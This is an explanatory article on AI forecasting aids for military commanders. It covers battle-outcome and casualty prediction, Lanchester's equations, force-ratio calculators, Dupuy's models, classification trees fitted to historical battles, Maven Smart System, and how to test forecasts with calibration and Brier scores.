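# AI forecasts for military commanders: predicting battle outcomes and soldiers' casualty risk, and the place of human judgement

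## What a commander decides and what a forecasting aid provides

AI forecasting for military commanders uses software to estimate, before a battle, how likely an attack is to succeed, how long it will take and how many of the commander's soldiers will be killed or wounded. It is a type of decision-support system, a program that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote them by hand as intricate decision trees. Machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from large numbers of examples, has since replaced much of that handwritten logic.

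Armed forces now use these systems widely, mainly to find targets and match weapons to them. Forecasting the battle itself is much harder, and there is little public information about it.

### One attack, from mission to order

An invented example shows where a forecast would fit into a commander's decisions. A brigade orders one of its battalions, about 600 soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, to take a village by dawn on Thursday so that another unit can cross the bridge behind it. Roughly 100 enemy soldiers hold the village, and some civilians have stayed.

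US Army doctrine divides the work between receiving a mission and issuing an order into seven steps, and other Western armies follow similar procedures. After the battalion receives its mission, the commander sets a timetable that leaves the companies most of the remaining time to prepare. During mission analysis, the staff then works out what the order requires and what the ground allows, and the intelligence officer writes down what the defenders will most likely do and the most damaging thing they could do. This is already a forecast, though it seldom includes numbers. The commander then gives guidance, including how much risk the battalion may take.

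In the third step, the staff develops candidate plans, called courses of action. There might be two. In the night plan, infantry walk in through the woods to the west, without a barrage. In the armoured plan, vehicles drive up the eastern road behind artillery fire. The fourth step is a war game, in which officers work through each plan on the map, move by move, with one of them playing the enemy. They note where the attack stalls, how much ammunition it uses and how many soldiers it loses. A forecasting aid fits most naturally here because the officers are already estimating results, largely from experience and standard planning figures.

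In the fifth step, the staff compares the plans against criteria such as speed, losses and danger to civilians, often in a table with a weight for each criterion. The commander then approves a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work, and in the last step the staff writes the order. A forecast can fill in the table, but it can't supply the weights.

### Awareness, planning and prediction

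Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed the decision aids that companies and governments were then building or advertising, most of them American, and sorted their tasks into three categories. Situational awareness covers what is there now, and includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution covers what to do about it, from choosing artillery targets to drafting courses of action. Prediction covers what will happen, and includes tasks as different as forecasting when a truck will need a new part and forecasting combat outcomes or a plan's chance of success.

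For the battalion, awareness is a map showing the defenders' mortar, planning is a proposed route through the woods, and prediction is an estimate that the night plan has a 60% chance of working.

That last statement has the weakest support, as a comparison with weather forecasting shows. People have observed the weather for a very long time, instruments measure it densely, and it follows physical laws that scientists understand reasonably well, yet Probasco and colleagues point out that forecasts stay reliable for only a week or so. Forecasters have far less to work with when predicting an attack on a defended village, because the defenders hide what they have and can change their plans once they work out the attacker's. Probasco and colleagues see much less reason for suspicion where physics does govern the result, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile. Software can predict fairly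 well where a shell will land, but it is harder to predict whether the defenders will run when it does. Few combat models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately checked against reality, and any buyer of such a tool takes on this problem of data and scope.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who has watched a thousand flips of a coin can learn that heads comes up about half the time, but still cannot predict the next flip. If the enemy commander has not yet decided whether to reinforce the village, 60% may be the best forecast any tool could give.

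The headings overlap. Importantly, planning aids also depend on prediction, which the word "planning" tends to hide. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides the same field into description, prediction and prescription, where prescription means recommending the most effective course of action. Software that recommends the night plan over the armoured plan because it is more effective has to estimate how each would turn out, even if it never displays a probability. A planning aid can therefore have all the weaknesses of a combat forecast without looking like one.

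### Prediction and judgement

A commander with a good forecast still has to decide what to do. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. It defines prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, and judgement as specifying what each result is worth and what limits apply in pursuing it.

An example with invented numbers for the village shows how a commander's judgement combines with a forecast. The night plan has a 60% chance of success, with 20 soldiers expected to be killed or wounded. The armoured plan has an 85% chance, with 35 expected to be killed or wounded. Let V be the value of holding the village at dawn, measured as the number of killed and wounded the commander would accept for it. The night plan is then worth 0.60V − 20 and the armoured plan 0.85V − 35. The armoured plan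 is better when 0.25V exceeds 15, that is, when V is above 60. Between about 33 and 60, the night plan is better. Below 33, neither attack is worth making, and the commander should ask brigade for a different mission.

The forecast supplies every number in that calculation except V, which determines the decision. V depends on how badly the brigade needs the bridge, and that depends on the purpose of the operation. The calculation is also crude, because it leaves out civilians and uses only the average number of casualties. An average of 35 casualties could mean about 35 in every attack, or 20 in nine attacks out of ten and 170 in the tenth. A commander could reasonably accept one of these risks and refuse the other.

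Goldfarb and Lindsay go further and argue that better prediction makes judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. Somebody has to decide what each forecast's possible results are worth, so an army with many forecasts needs more people who can do that well, including junior ones. They expect software to replace people only where data are plentiful and the goal is easy to state in advance, as in much of logistics and administration. They expect people and machines to work together in intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgement is hard. They leave strategy and command to people, because the data are sparse and the judgement is hard. The village attack falls between the last two groups, because the battalion has good data on its own soldiers, vehicles and terrain but hardly any on how comparable attacks turned out.

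The distinction still holds, but it needs more care in use than it did when the essay appeared in 2020. Language models can now draft a plan or answer a question about the law of armed conflict, and the text they produce looks very much like judgement. If a program ranks the armoured plan first, it contains some value of V, which came from a developer, from a staff officer who set the weights, or from patterns in the text on which the model trained. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe how one judgement, specified in advance, can govern many later cases. That works for spare parts, but in the village it would mean that somebody who had never heard of the bridge had decided what it was worth.

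The forecast itself also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to define "success" before a program can estimate its probability. For example, the probability that a battalion holds the village at dawn will differ from the probability that it does so with the bridge intact.

### What a probability claims

All of this arithmetic assumes that 60% means something. Four terms are enough to say what.

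A *probability forecast* gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated time, such as "a 60% chance that the battalion holds the village at dawn on Thursday". The event must be defined precisely, because a vague forecast can't be shown to be wrong. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of Croesus, king of Lydia, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. The oracle had not said which empire would fall, so the prophecy would have come true whichever side lost.

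The *base rate* is how often an event happens in the whole group, before anything is known about the case at hand. If 55 of 100 past battalion attacks on defended villages succeeded, the base rate is 55%. A forecasting aid should predict more accurately than the base rate alone. The base rate also suggests a more honest way to present a forecast. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that shows a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows how often unrest followed when the same indicators appeared before. A commander who sees the second display can ask which past cases it includes and whether they resemble the current one.

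A forecasting tool is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the attacks it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. One failed attack is almost no evidence about calibration, since about three in ten of those attacks should fail even if the tool is well calibrated.

*Discrimination* is a tool's ability to distinguish cases where an event happens from cases where it doesn't. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the tool scores a random case with the event above a random case without it. For example, if the successful attack has the higher score in 80% of random pairs of one success and one failure, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0.

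A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Software that answered "55%" for every attack would have perfect calibration in the example above, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it could not help a commander choose between two plans. Software that gave 95% to every attack that went on to succeed and 90% to every attack that failed would have an AUC of 1.0, but a commander who trusted it would order hopeless attacks believing they had a 90% chance of success. The calculation with V needs calibrated numbers, so a high AUC advertised by a vendor does not show whether a commander can use the tool for that calculation.

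### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. The software company Palantir is its main builder. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals, documents and other feeds onto one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user who selects a target can compare the aircraft or guns that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and see them ranked. The user can then order the strike and watch the result.

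Maven has spread quickly. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that it had over 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from a growth rate that Palantir claims, so the official count is safer. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, having already moved its routine situation reports onto it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Access is a weak measure of use, though. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted sources who cautioned in August that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

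The interface includes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. An officer types a question in ordinary English, and the model searches the platform's data and writes a summary. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude has done this work. It also reports that in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these, if any, would be used in Maven. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief as saying that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Interpreting intent is close to prediction, but his remark gives no record of how often the models interpreted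 it correctly.

Reporters saw Maven in use at African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, where staff used the system to direct an artillery strike. A human approved the target and gave the order. A lieutenant colonel said that the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. Unnamed military and industry sources told CBS that Maven's interface still relied on Claude. The time saving is one officer's estimate for a single targeting decision in a drill, and it doesn't show whether anyone can predict how a battle will go.

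The same is true of the most quoted figure about Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. That is a large saving in staff, even allowing for the fact that the 2022 figure comes from an exercise and the 2003 figure from a war. Stanley claims that Maven and a companion data platform enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran. That figure also measures volume, and it includes any strikes that should never have happened. This is a practical concern, because a girls' school in Minab was bombed on the first day of the war.

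Sorted by the kind of support they give, the functions with a public description look like this:

| Function | Kind of support | Public status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects in video and satellite images | Awareness | In use |
| Combining feeds and force positions on one map | Awareness | In use |
| Answering questions in plain English | Awareness | In use |
| Ranking weapons for a chosen target | Targeting | In use |
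| Drafting courses of action with a language model | Planning | Shown in a 2023 Palantir demonstration; extent of real use unclear |
| Forecasting ammunition needs inside Maven | Prediction of supply | A proposal by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| Simulating battles to develop new tactics | Prediction, for experiments | A Pentagon project, Ender's Foundry, which Stanley describes |
| Estimating a ground attack's chance of success or its casualties | Prediction of combat | No public account of a fielded function |

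The last row needs some care. Palantir's list of Maven's basic capabilities, as CSIS reproduces it, has six entries, and none is a forecast of combat results. The nearest entry, "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution", is broad. The list is also openly incomplete, and much about such systems is secret. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* says that Maven "ranks courses of action", but in context the phrase refers to ways of striking a target that the system has already confirmed, rather than to plans like those the battalion compares.

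Tools for war-gaming the battle itself exist on paper and in laboratories. Probasco and colleagues list Anticipe, which the French company Thales offers with a built-in war-gaming tool, and Wolf Howl, a Johns Hopkins project whose developers promise that commanders will be able to war-game different strategies within a set time or risk tolerance. Both descriptions come from the organisations behind the tools. The battalion outside the village would still rely mainly on its own officers for the fourth step of its planning, the war game on the map.

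## Combining variables into a forecast of a battle

A combat model is a set of equations, rules or learned weights that turns facts about two forces into an expected result. Officers do something similar in their heads when they decide that they would lose more soldiers on the eastern road than in the woods. With a model, they have to write down how much each fact counts. Those weights can come from reasoning about how fire wears down a force, from scores for weapons, from historians' judgements about old battles, or from a program that searches battle records for patterns.

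### Lanchester's equations

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known combat equations in 1916, in a book about what aircraft would do to warfare. He imagined a fight in which every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

A and B are the numbers still fighting on each side. The constant α is the number of enemies that one soldier of side A puts out of action per hour, and β is the same for side B. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

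αA² − βB² = constant

This is the square law. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 700 of equal quality until one side has nobody left. The constant is 1,000² − 700² = 510,000, so the larger side ends with √510,000, or about 714 soldiers, having lost about 286. Its size helps it in two ways, because it has more people shooting and the enemy must divide its fire among more people.

Under this law, a side therefore does better when it sends all its soldiers into battle together. If the larger side sends its 1,000 soldiers forward in two halves, the 700 beat the first 500 and still have about 490 left. The second 500 then win, but only 100 of them survive.

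Numbers matter more than quality under Lanchester's square law, which multiplies a force's effectiveness by the square of its headcount. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), a US Army major's study of where these methods came from, repeats one of Lanchester's examples. A force of 500 with magazine rifles loses 100 soldiers, while 1,000 enemies with slower breech-loading rifles lose 200. The fight is even because each side has lost a fifth of its strength. Since the first force is half the size of the second, the square law implies that a magazine rifle is four times as effective as a breech-loader.

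If each of the 700 soldiers is 2.0 times as effective as each of the 1,000, the constant becomes 1,000² − 2.0 × 700² = 20,000, and the larger side still wins, with about 141 soldiers left. Raising the effectiveness estimate by 5%, to 2.1, changes the constant to −29,000, and the smaller side wins instead, with √(29,000 / 2.1), or about 118, soldiers left.

Nobody can estimate the effectiveness of soldiers to within 5%. *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (Coban, 2001) cites research by David Rowland in which soldiers in real combat achieved as little as a tenth of what they achieved in exercises or simulations. A staff that estimated effectiveness from exercises could therefore be wrong by far more than the margin that decides this fight.

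The equations also produce a single result, so to get a probability the staff has to treat an input as uncertain. In this example, the smaller side wins if it is more than about 2.04 times as effective as the larger side. If the staff thinks every value from 1.8 to 2.2 is equally likely, the larger side wins in about 60% of cases. Raising the range by 0.1, to 1.9–2.3, lowers that figure to about 35%. Both percentages mainly reflect how unsure the staff is about one number, even though they look like forecasts of the battle.

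Lanchester had a different law for other kinds of fighting. In a hand-to-hand fight on a narrow front, the extra soldiers of the larger side stand behind and wait, so the two sides trade losses one for one. Something similar happens when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a shell aimed at nobody in particular hits more people where more people are standing. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

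dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB, so that αA − βB = constant

This is the linear law, which removes the extra advantage that the square law gives the larger side. The 1,000 now beat the 700 with only 300 left. If the smaller side is 2.0 times as effective, it wins with 200 left under the linear law but loses under the square law, so the predicted winner depends on which law the modeller chooses.

Neither law fits the village well. Attackers crossing open ground face aimed fire, while much of the fire at the defenders is unaimed because they are hidden in cellars. *Automated Support for Battle Operational–Strategic Decision-Making* (2021) lists a mixed version, designed for regular troops fighting guerrillas they cannot see. It also gives a general form, in which a side's loss rate is a constant times the enemy's number raised to the power p and its own number raised to the power q. Setting p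 = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law, and setting both to 1 gives the linear law. Setting p = 0 and q = 1 gives the logarithmic law, in which losses depend only on the side's own size. An analyst can then estimate the exponents from data.

The paper does this for the German invasion of Crete in 1941, refitting the two exponents and two loss rates as the battle goes on, each time to seven data points covering about three days. The nearly perfect fit is weak evidence for the equations, because four adjustable numbers can follow seven points closely even if the equations are wrong. Worse, the paper filled gaps in the historical casualty figures by assuming that the square law held, so some of the data the equations fitted came from the equations themselves.

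Lanchester's equations also leave out terrain, although modellers can add it. *Continuous Flow Model of a Historical Battle* (2022) spreads the two forces over a map of Pickett's Charge, the failed Confederate attack at Gettysburg in 1863, and simulates the fight with and without the hills and obstacles. On flat ground, the model gives about 1,945 Union and 5,819 Confederate casualties. With the real terrain, Union casualties fall by about 200 and Confederate casualties rise by about 300, because the ground slows the attackers while they are under fire. Both terrain figures fall within historians' range. The attack fails in both versions, but a commander would want to know that the terrain adds about 300 casualties to the attacking side.

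The equations also have no rule for when a side stops fighting, which is a more serious omission because real units break off long before their last soldier is lost. If the 700 soldiers in the first example withdraw after losing 30%, the larger side has lost about 134 soldiers, less than half the 286 it loses in a fight to the end. Christian makes the same point by citing the analyst Janice Fain, who concluded that a force's willpower and other options affect whether it leaves the field after 100 casualties or 1,000.

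The equations have lasted because they need few inputs and anyone can check the arithmetic. According to Christian, nearly all military simulations until at least the 1990s used a version of the square law. Historical support is thin, though. He reports that a study of about 1,500 engagements found none, and that Fain got reliable casualty rates from 60 Second World War battles only after replacing headcounts with broader scores of combat power.

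### Weighted force ratios

Most staffs divide their own strength by the enemy's and compare the ratio with a figure from a manual, which is simpler than using a differential equation. *Tip of the Spear*, by Litvinas, Azevedo and colleagues, gives the current US Army figures. An attacker needs 3 to 1 against a prepared defence and 2.5 to 1 against a hasty one, and a defender can hold each kind of position when outnumbered by the same ratio.

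Whether an attacker meets the 3 to 1 rule depends on which soldiers are counted. By headcount, the battalion outside the village has 600 soldiers against 100, or 6 to 1, which is well above the rule. But many of the 600 drive trucks, fire mortars or wait in reserve. If two companies of 120 make the assault, the ratio is 2.4 to 1, which falls short. The US Army's 1955 manual for umpires in training exercises, the first to put force ratios into Army doctrine, counted only the units physically engaged, but later users counted whole armies. Christian describes a debate about the defence of Western Europe in the journal *International Security* in the 1980s, in which prominent scholars disagreed about whether 3 to 1 applied to a whole front or only to the point of attack, and never settled the question.

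William DePuy, the general who built Army doctrine around the 3:1 ratio in 1976, later wrote that Army analysts had found a ratio of 2.6:1 and that the Army used 3:1 because it was "a good round figure".

Counting heads ignores equipment, so the Army's correlation-of-forces calculator counts weighted units. A planner lists each type of unit on both sides, and the spreadsheet multiplies the number of each type by a score for its fighting value:

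force ratio = Σ(friendly units × score) / Σ(enemy units × score)

The Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies historical combat data, traces the tool to tables in student workbooks that the Army's staff college used in the 1980s and 1990s. The college turned the tables into a spreadsheet. It stopped updating the workbooks in the early 2000s, while the Army was focused on insurgencies, and produced a new calculator in 2012.

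The calculator's advantage is that a captain can fill it in within minutes and see every score. Its main defect is that it adds up unit scores without accounting for which units they face. Attack helicopters beat tanks, tanks beat air-defence units, and air-defence units beat attack helicopters, which Litvinas and colleagues compare to rock, paper, scissors. In one of their scenarios, a tank battalion attacks another tank battalion, and the calculator gives the attacker a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Adding a company of attack helicopters raises the ratio to 2.43 to 1. If the defender then swaps some tanks for air-defence vehicles with the same total score, the ratio stays at 2.43 to 1, although the helicopters may no longer be able to get near the battlefield.

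Modellers can fix this by using equations like Lanchester's with a separate loss rate for each weapon type against each enemy type. With ten types on each side, that requires 200 rates, many of which nobody has measured. Modellers still use the single score partly because the alternative needs so much data.

The ratio also leaves out surprise. Litvinas and colleagues simulated an ambush between two identical infantry platoons. The ratio was 1 to 1, while doctrine calls for 2.5 to 1, but in one of the two common outcomes the ambushers still destroyed the enemy platoon.

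Past battles give the 3-to-1 rule little support. Coban cites a thesis by Faruk Yigit in which attackers with an advantage of at least 3 to 1 won 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for attackers in general. The Dupuy Institute's *Analysis for Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024) reports that attackers in its data from the European theatre of the Second World War won 79% of the time with an advantage of between 1.15 and 1.88 to 1.

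Numbers may matter more than this suggests, because commanders choose their battles. A commander who attacks at 1.5 to 1 usually has another advantage, such as better troops or surprise, and those without one wait for reinforcements or do not attack. The record therefore contains few of the weak attacks in which greater numbers might have changed the outcome. Coban's data weakly support this explanation, since attackers with a larger advantage in numbers tended to have a slightly smaller one in training and leadership. The same problem affects any model trained on battles that commanders chose to fight.

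### Dupuy's models

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and historian, thought that history could supply the missing factors. His Quantified Judgement Model, which he developed in the 1970s, starts from weapon scores, as the calculator does. It then adjusts them for circumstances and for the quality of the troops. In outline, each side's combat power is the product of three terms:

combat power = weapon strength × circumstances × combat effectiveness value

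The circumstances include terrain, weather, season, posture (attacking, or defending from hasty or fortified positions), surprise and air superiority. Each has a table of multipliers. The side with more combat power is the predicted winner.

An example with invented scores shows how the variables combine. The attackers at the village have weapons worth 3,000 points and the defenders 1,200, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Multipliers of 1.3 for terrain and 1.4 for prepared positions raise the defenders' power to 2,184, reducing the attackers' advantage to about 1.4 to 1. If the defenders are also better soldiers, with a combat effectiveness value of 1.5, their power rises to 3,276 and the model forecasts that the attack fails.

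The last term can decide the battle, and it is the hardest to know. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes it as covering leadership, training, morale, cohesion and even luck. To calculate it, Dupuy ran the model on a past battle without the term, compared the forecast with what had happened, and attributed the difference to the quality of the troops. The value therefore includes the model's other errors about that battle. It is of some use when the same two armies meet again, but much less against an enemy nobody has fought. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, also cites South African mathematicians who found discrepancies in Dupuy's formula for the term.

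The successor, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, keeps the original's structure, revises many of the tables and adds new ones, including one for fatigue. The Dupuy Institute has published how both models calculate losses. The original took a standard daily rate, 2.8% for an attacker and 1.5% for a defender, and multiplied it by factors for the size of the force, its mission, the force ratio, day or night, and special conditions. The successor starts from 4% of the attackers or 6% of the defenders and applies twelve multipliers: posture, the opponent's effectiveness, surprise, force ratio, size, terrain, weather, season, rate of advance, river or beach crossings, day or night, and fatigue.

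With every multiplier set to 1, the battalion's 600 soldiers would suffer 24 losses in a day. Attacking at night multiplies that by 0.7 or 0.8, which gives 17 to 19. If the defenders achieve complete surprise, a further multiplier of up to 2.5 raises the figure to as many as 42 to 48. An actual run of the model would give higher figures, because it also raises the loss rate for small forces.

This calculation is easy to follow, and a commander can dispute any line of it. But errors in the factors multiply too, so if each of the twelve is 10% too high, the result is about three times too high.

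The model's tables also mean little outside a certain range. Its builders checked it against 149 engagements, most of which lasted between one and three days. For a shorter battle, it scales down a full day's losses in proportion to the time, so it predicts a quarter of a day's losses for a six-hour attack. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute warned in 1996 that this must be too low, because short battles usually lack the quiet periods that long ones include. His warning applies to the attack on the village, which has to be over by dawn.

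Lawrence and his colleagues then compared the model with 76 battalion-sized fights and changed it where it failed. It had badly underestimated losses in battles against the Japanese army of the Second World War, so they multiplied both sides' losses by 2.5, a figure based on seven engagements, whenever one side valued the mission far above its soldiers' lives. To their surprise, this also worked reasonably well for Vietnamese communist forces. The weights in Dupuy's models therefore also come from data, but people adjust them a few battles at a time and write down the reason for each change.

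Christian calls such models backwards looking and says they need too many inputs that an enemy will try to hide. The Dupuy Institute's *An Examination of Force Ratios* (2023), a reply that borrows his title, points to the forecast of the 1991 Gulf War that Dupuy presented to Congress and published in a book before the war. Publishing a forecast beforehand is a better test than most combat models face, but this was only one war, between very unequal sides. Christian's complaint about inputs still stands, because the battalion's intelligence officer would have to estimate the defenders' weapons, morale and training by tomorrow evening.

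### Fitting a model to past battles

To build a statistical model, an analyst supplies a table of past battles, and a program finds the weights that best separate victories from defeats.

Most published work of this kind uses one dataset. In 1983 the US Army paid Dupuy's research organisation to compile data on 601 battles, and later editions were slightly larger. *CDB90*, an open version of the 1990 edition, lists each battle's date and place, the strengths and losses of both sides, the winner, the duration, and details such as fortifications, tactics, weather and the width of the front. The battles run from 1600 to the second half of the twentieth century. The dataset is very small for machine learning, and much of it covers armies that fought with muskets.

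Army analysts fitted a curve to 427 of these battles. As Coban describes it, their best predictor was an "advantage" measure, half the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's percentage losses to the defender's. Their formula gives an attacker who lost 20% while the defender lost 10% about a 15% chance of having won. With the losses reversed, the chance is about 84%. The relationship is strong, but the formula takes both sides' casualties as inputs, so a commander would have to predict those before using it to forecast a battle.

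Coban, a student at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used variables that mostly describe conditions that exist before the fighting starts. He fitted classification trees to 658 battles from 1600 to 1982, 60% of which the attackers had won. A classification tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, the program tries every variable and every possible cut-off, such as "is the force ratio below 0.4?", and keeps the question that best separates attackers' wins from defenders' wins. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Each branch ends in a set of similar battles, and the forecast for a new battle is the most common outcome in its set.

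Seven of his variables were measurements or plain descriptions: the ratios of troops, artillery, tanks, cavalry and air sorties, the attacker's tactics and the defender's posture. Eleven recorded historians' judgements about which side had the advantage in areas such as leadership, morale, surprise and initiative. Eight described terrain and weather. In the tests below, each tree learned from earlier battles and predicted later ones. The figures are the share of predictions that were correct.

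| Battles predicted | Always answering "the attacker wins" | Tree with measured variables | Tree that also uses historians' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 battles, 1799–1847 | 55% | 45% | 80% |
| 82 battles, 1916–1918 | 68% | 43% | 76% |
| 71 battles, 1944–1945 | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| 73 battles, 1950–1982 | 70% | 71% | 66% |

The measured variables alone were almost useless for forecasting these battles. In the two older periods they did worse than a rule that ignores all information about the battle, and in the most recent period they correctly predicted only about one more battle in 73 than that rule did. Adding the historians' judgements improved the forecasts a great deal before 1919, less in 1944 and 1945, and not at all after 1950.

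Coban's most impressive figure is 87% correct predictions for the 32 battles of 1944 and 1945 that had a clear-cut result. Predicting that the attacker would win every time would have been correct for 84% of them, or one battle fewer.

A worse problem with the judged variables is that a historian who records which side had better leadership already knows who won. In Coban's data, attackers with the leadership advantage won 92% of their battles, and defenders with it won 88%. Leadership may really be that powerful, or historians may tend to find good leadership on the winning side. Robert Helmbold, who supervised the database, told Coban that either view was reasonable, and that on the second view the results from these variables carry no weight. The same doubt applies to Dupuy's combat effectiveness value, which is also derived from known results. Settling the matter would require judgements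 written down before the battle, but Helmbold pointed out that such records raise problems of secrecy.

None of the trees used terrain or weather. This seems odd, because the shape of the ground changed the casualties by hundreds in the simulated Pickett's Charge. The likely explanation is that the data describe terrain and weather too poorly for a program to learn their effects. The table reduces each battlefield to a few letters, and some of the letters are wrong. Coban found that 32 of the 33 battles coded as desert in the terrain column had a temperate climate in the weather column.

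### What learning adds, and what it hides

Learning weights from data has an advantage over setting them by hand because the weights can change when war does, without someone having to notice the change and revise them. Coban showed this by fitting 533 decision trees in sequence, each to 125 consecutive battles, and using each one to predict the next battle. The predictions were right 73% of the time. Before the Second World War, the first variable in the tree was usually leadership or initiative. From then on, it was often air sorties or artillery.

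However, the trees change late. Their error rate rose as high as 53% in some stretches of 30 predictions. It rose sharply in the mid-nineteenth century and during the two world wars, when new weapons arrived, and fell only once enough of the new battles had entered the training data. No battle in the table involved small attack drones, so a model fitted to it today would be at the start of another period of high error.

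Some researchers simulate battles to make up for the shortage of real ones. Litvinas and colleagues used OneSAF, a US Army simulation, to run two scenarios, an ambush and a tank battle, 20 times each, with half the runs used to train a model and half to test it. Their hidden Markov model assumes that one side or the other has the "momentum" at any moment and infers which from reports of who has seen or shot at whom, and at what range. It identified the outcome in 88% of the ambushes and 66% of the tank battles. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 10 or 20, so the researchers must have counted in some other way, and the samples are very small in any case. The model also relies on reports from a battle already under way, so it would help a commander decide whether to send in the reserve but not which plan to choose.

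An Air Force study by MacAllister and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees fitted to different samples of the data, to predict the results of simulated air operations. It was right 80% of the time when it had data on both sides and 60% when it had data on only one, which is closer to a commander's position. A simulation can supply any number of battles, but they all follow the rules its programmers wrote. If those rules are based on Lanchester's equations, a program trained on the results will relearn those equations.

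Language models offer another way around the shortage. *BattleAgent* (2024) uses them to simulate the participants in four historical battles and compares the simulated casualties with the record. For Crécy, where an English army beat a larger French one in 1346, every model tested correctly gave the French the higher casualty rate. GPT-4's results were fairly close to the historical figures, while Claude 3's varied widely from run to run. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But Crécy is among the most written-about battles of the Middle Ages, and any large language model has almost certainly trained on accounts of how it ended. The test is therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast the outcome at the village, for which no such accounts exist.

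Nobody can check the reasoning behind the forecasts that most of these methods produce. Dupuy, by contrast, gave his users the value of every multiplier, and a single classification tree fits on a page. One of Coban's trees, fitted to battles from 1805 to 1915, forecast defeat for certain attackers who had more than twice the defender's cavalry. It also forecast victory for any attacker with at least 4.9 times the defender's numbers, based on nine battles, all of which the attacker had won. A program that turned this branch into a probability would report 100%. An officer who reads the tree can see that the first rule is probably an accident of the data and that the second needs more than nine cases. A random forest combines hundreds of such rules, and the officer sees only the combined result. Litvinas and colleagues note that the Air Force forest could show which features were important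 but not how they affected the forecast, so a commander who learned that artillery was important would not know whether to bring more of it.

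## Testing a battle forecast before relying on it

A commander can test a program without following its reasoning, by having someone record its forecasts and later compare them with the results. The test needs care because a poor tool can look good in several ways, and even the best-documented test of a combat model did not avoid all of them.

### The order of the test

The testers first fix the question and the time limit, before anyone knows the answer. For the village, the question might be whether the battalion holds every building at 06:00 on Thursday. They need this precision because military records often leave it unclear who won. In 1996 and 1997, the Dupuy Institute ran Trevor Dupuy's later model on 76 battalion-sized battles, and Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)*, went through the 28 that the model got wrong on at least one of its two runs. In several of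 these, the winner was debatable. At Bouresches in 1918, the attackers advanced a kilometre, but the database gave them 5 points for accomplishing their mission and gave the defenders 6. The testers recorded a draw. Lawrence thought it could also have counted as a victory for the attackers, as the model had predicted.

Next, they hold back some battles for testing, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the results of any battles it was fitted to. Splitting by date is safest, with older battles for fitting and newer ones for testing, as Coban did with his classification trees. A random split is riskier because some battles are closely related. Lawrence's 76 battles include a British attack in 1945 in which one battalion carried on another's assault, and two fights that the testers cut in half because the defenders received reinforcements partway through. If one half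 of such a fight is used to train the model and the other half to test it, the training data already contains part of the answer.

The testers then need a simple rule to compare the tool with, such as "the larger side wins" or the base rate from earlier battles. A tool that can't beat such a rule isn't worth buying, however many variables it uses. Next, they score the tool's probabilities against the actual outcomes, and finally they check whether the coming battle resembles the ones in the test.

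### Scoring twenty battles

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better.

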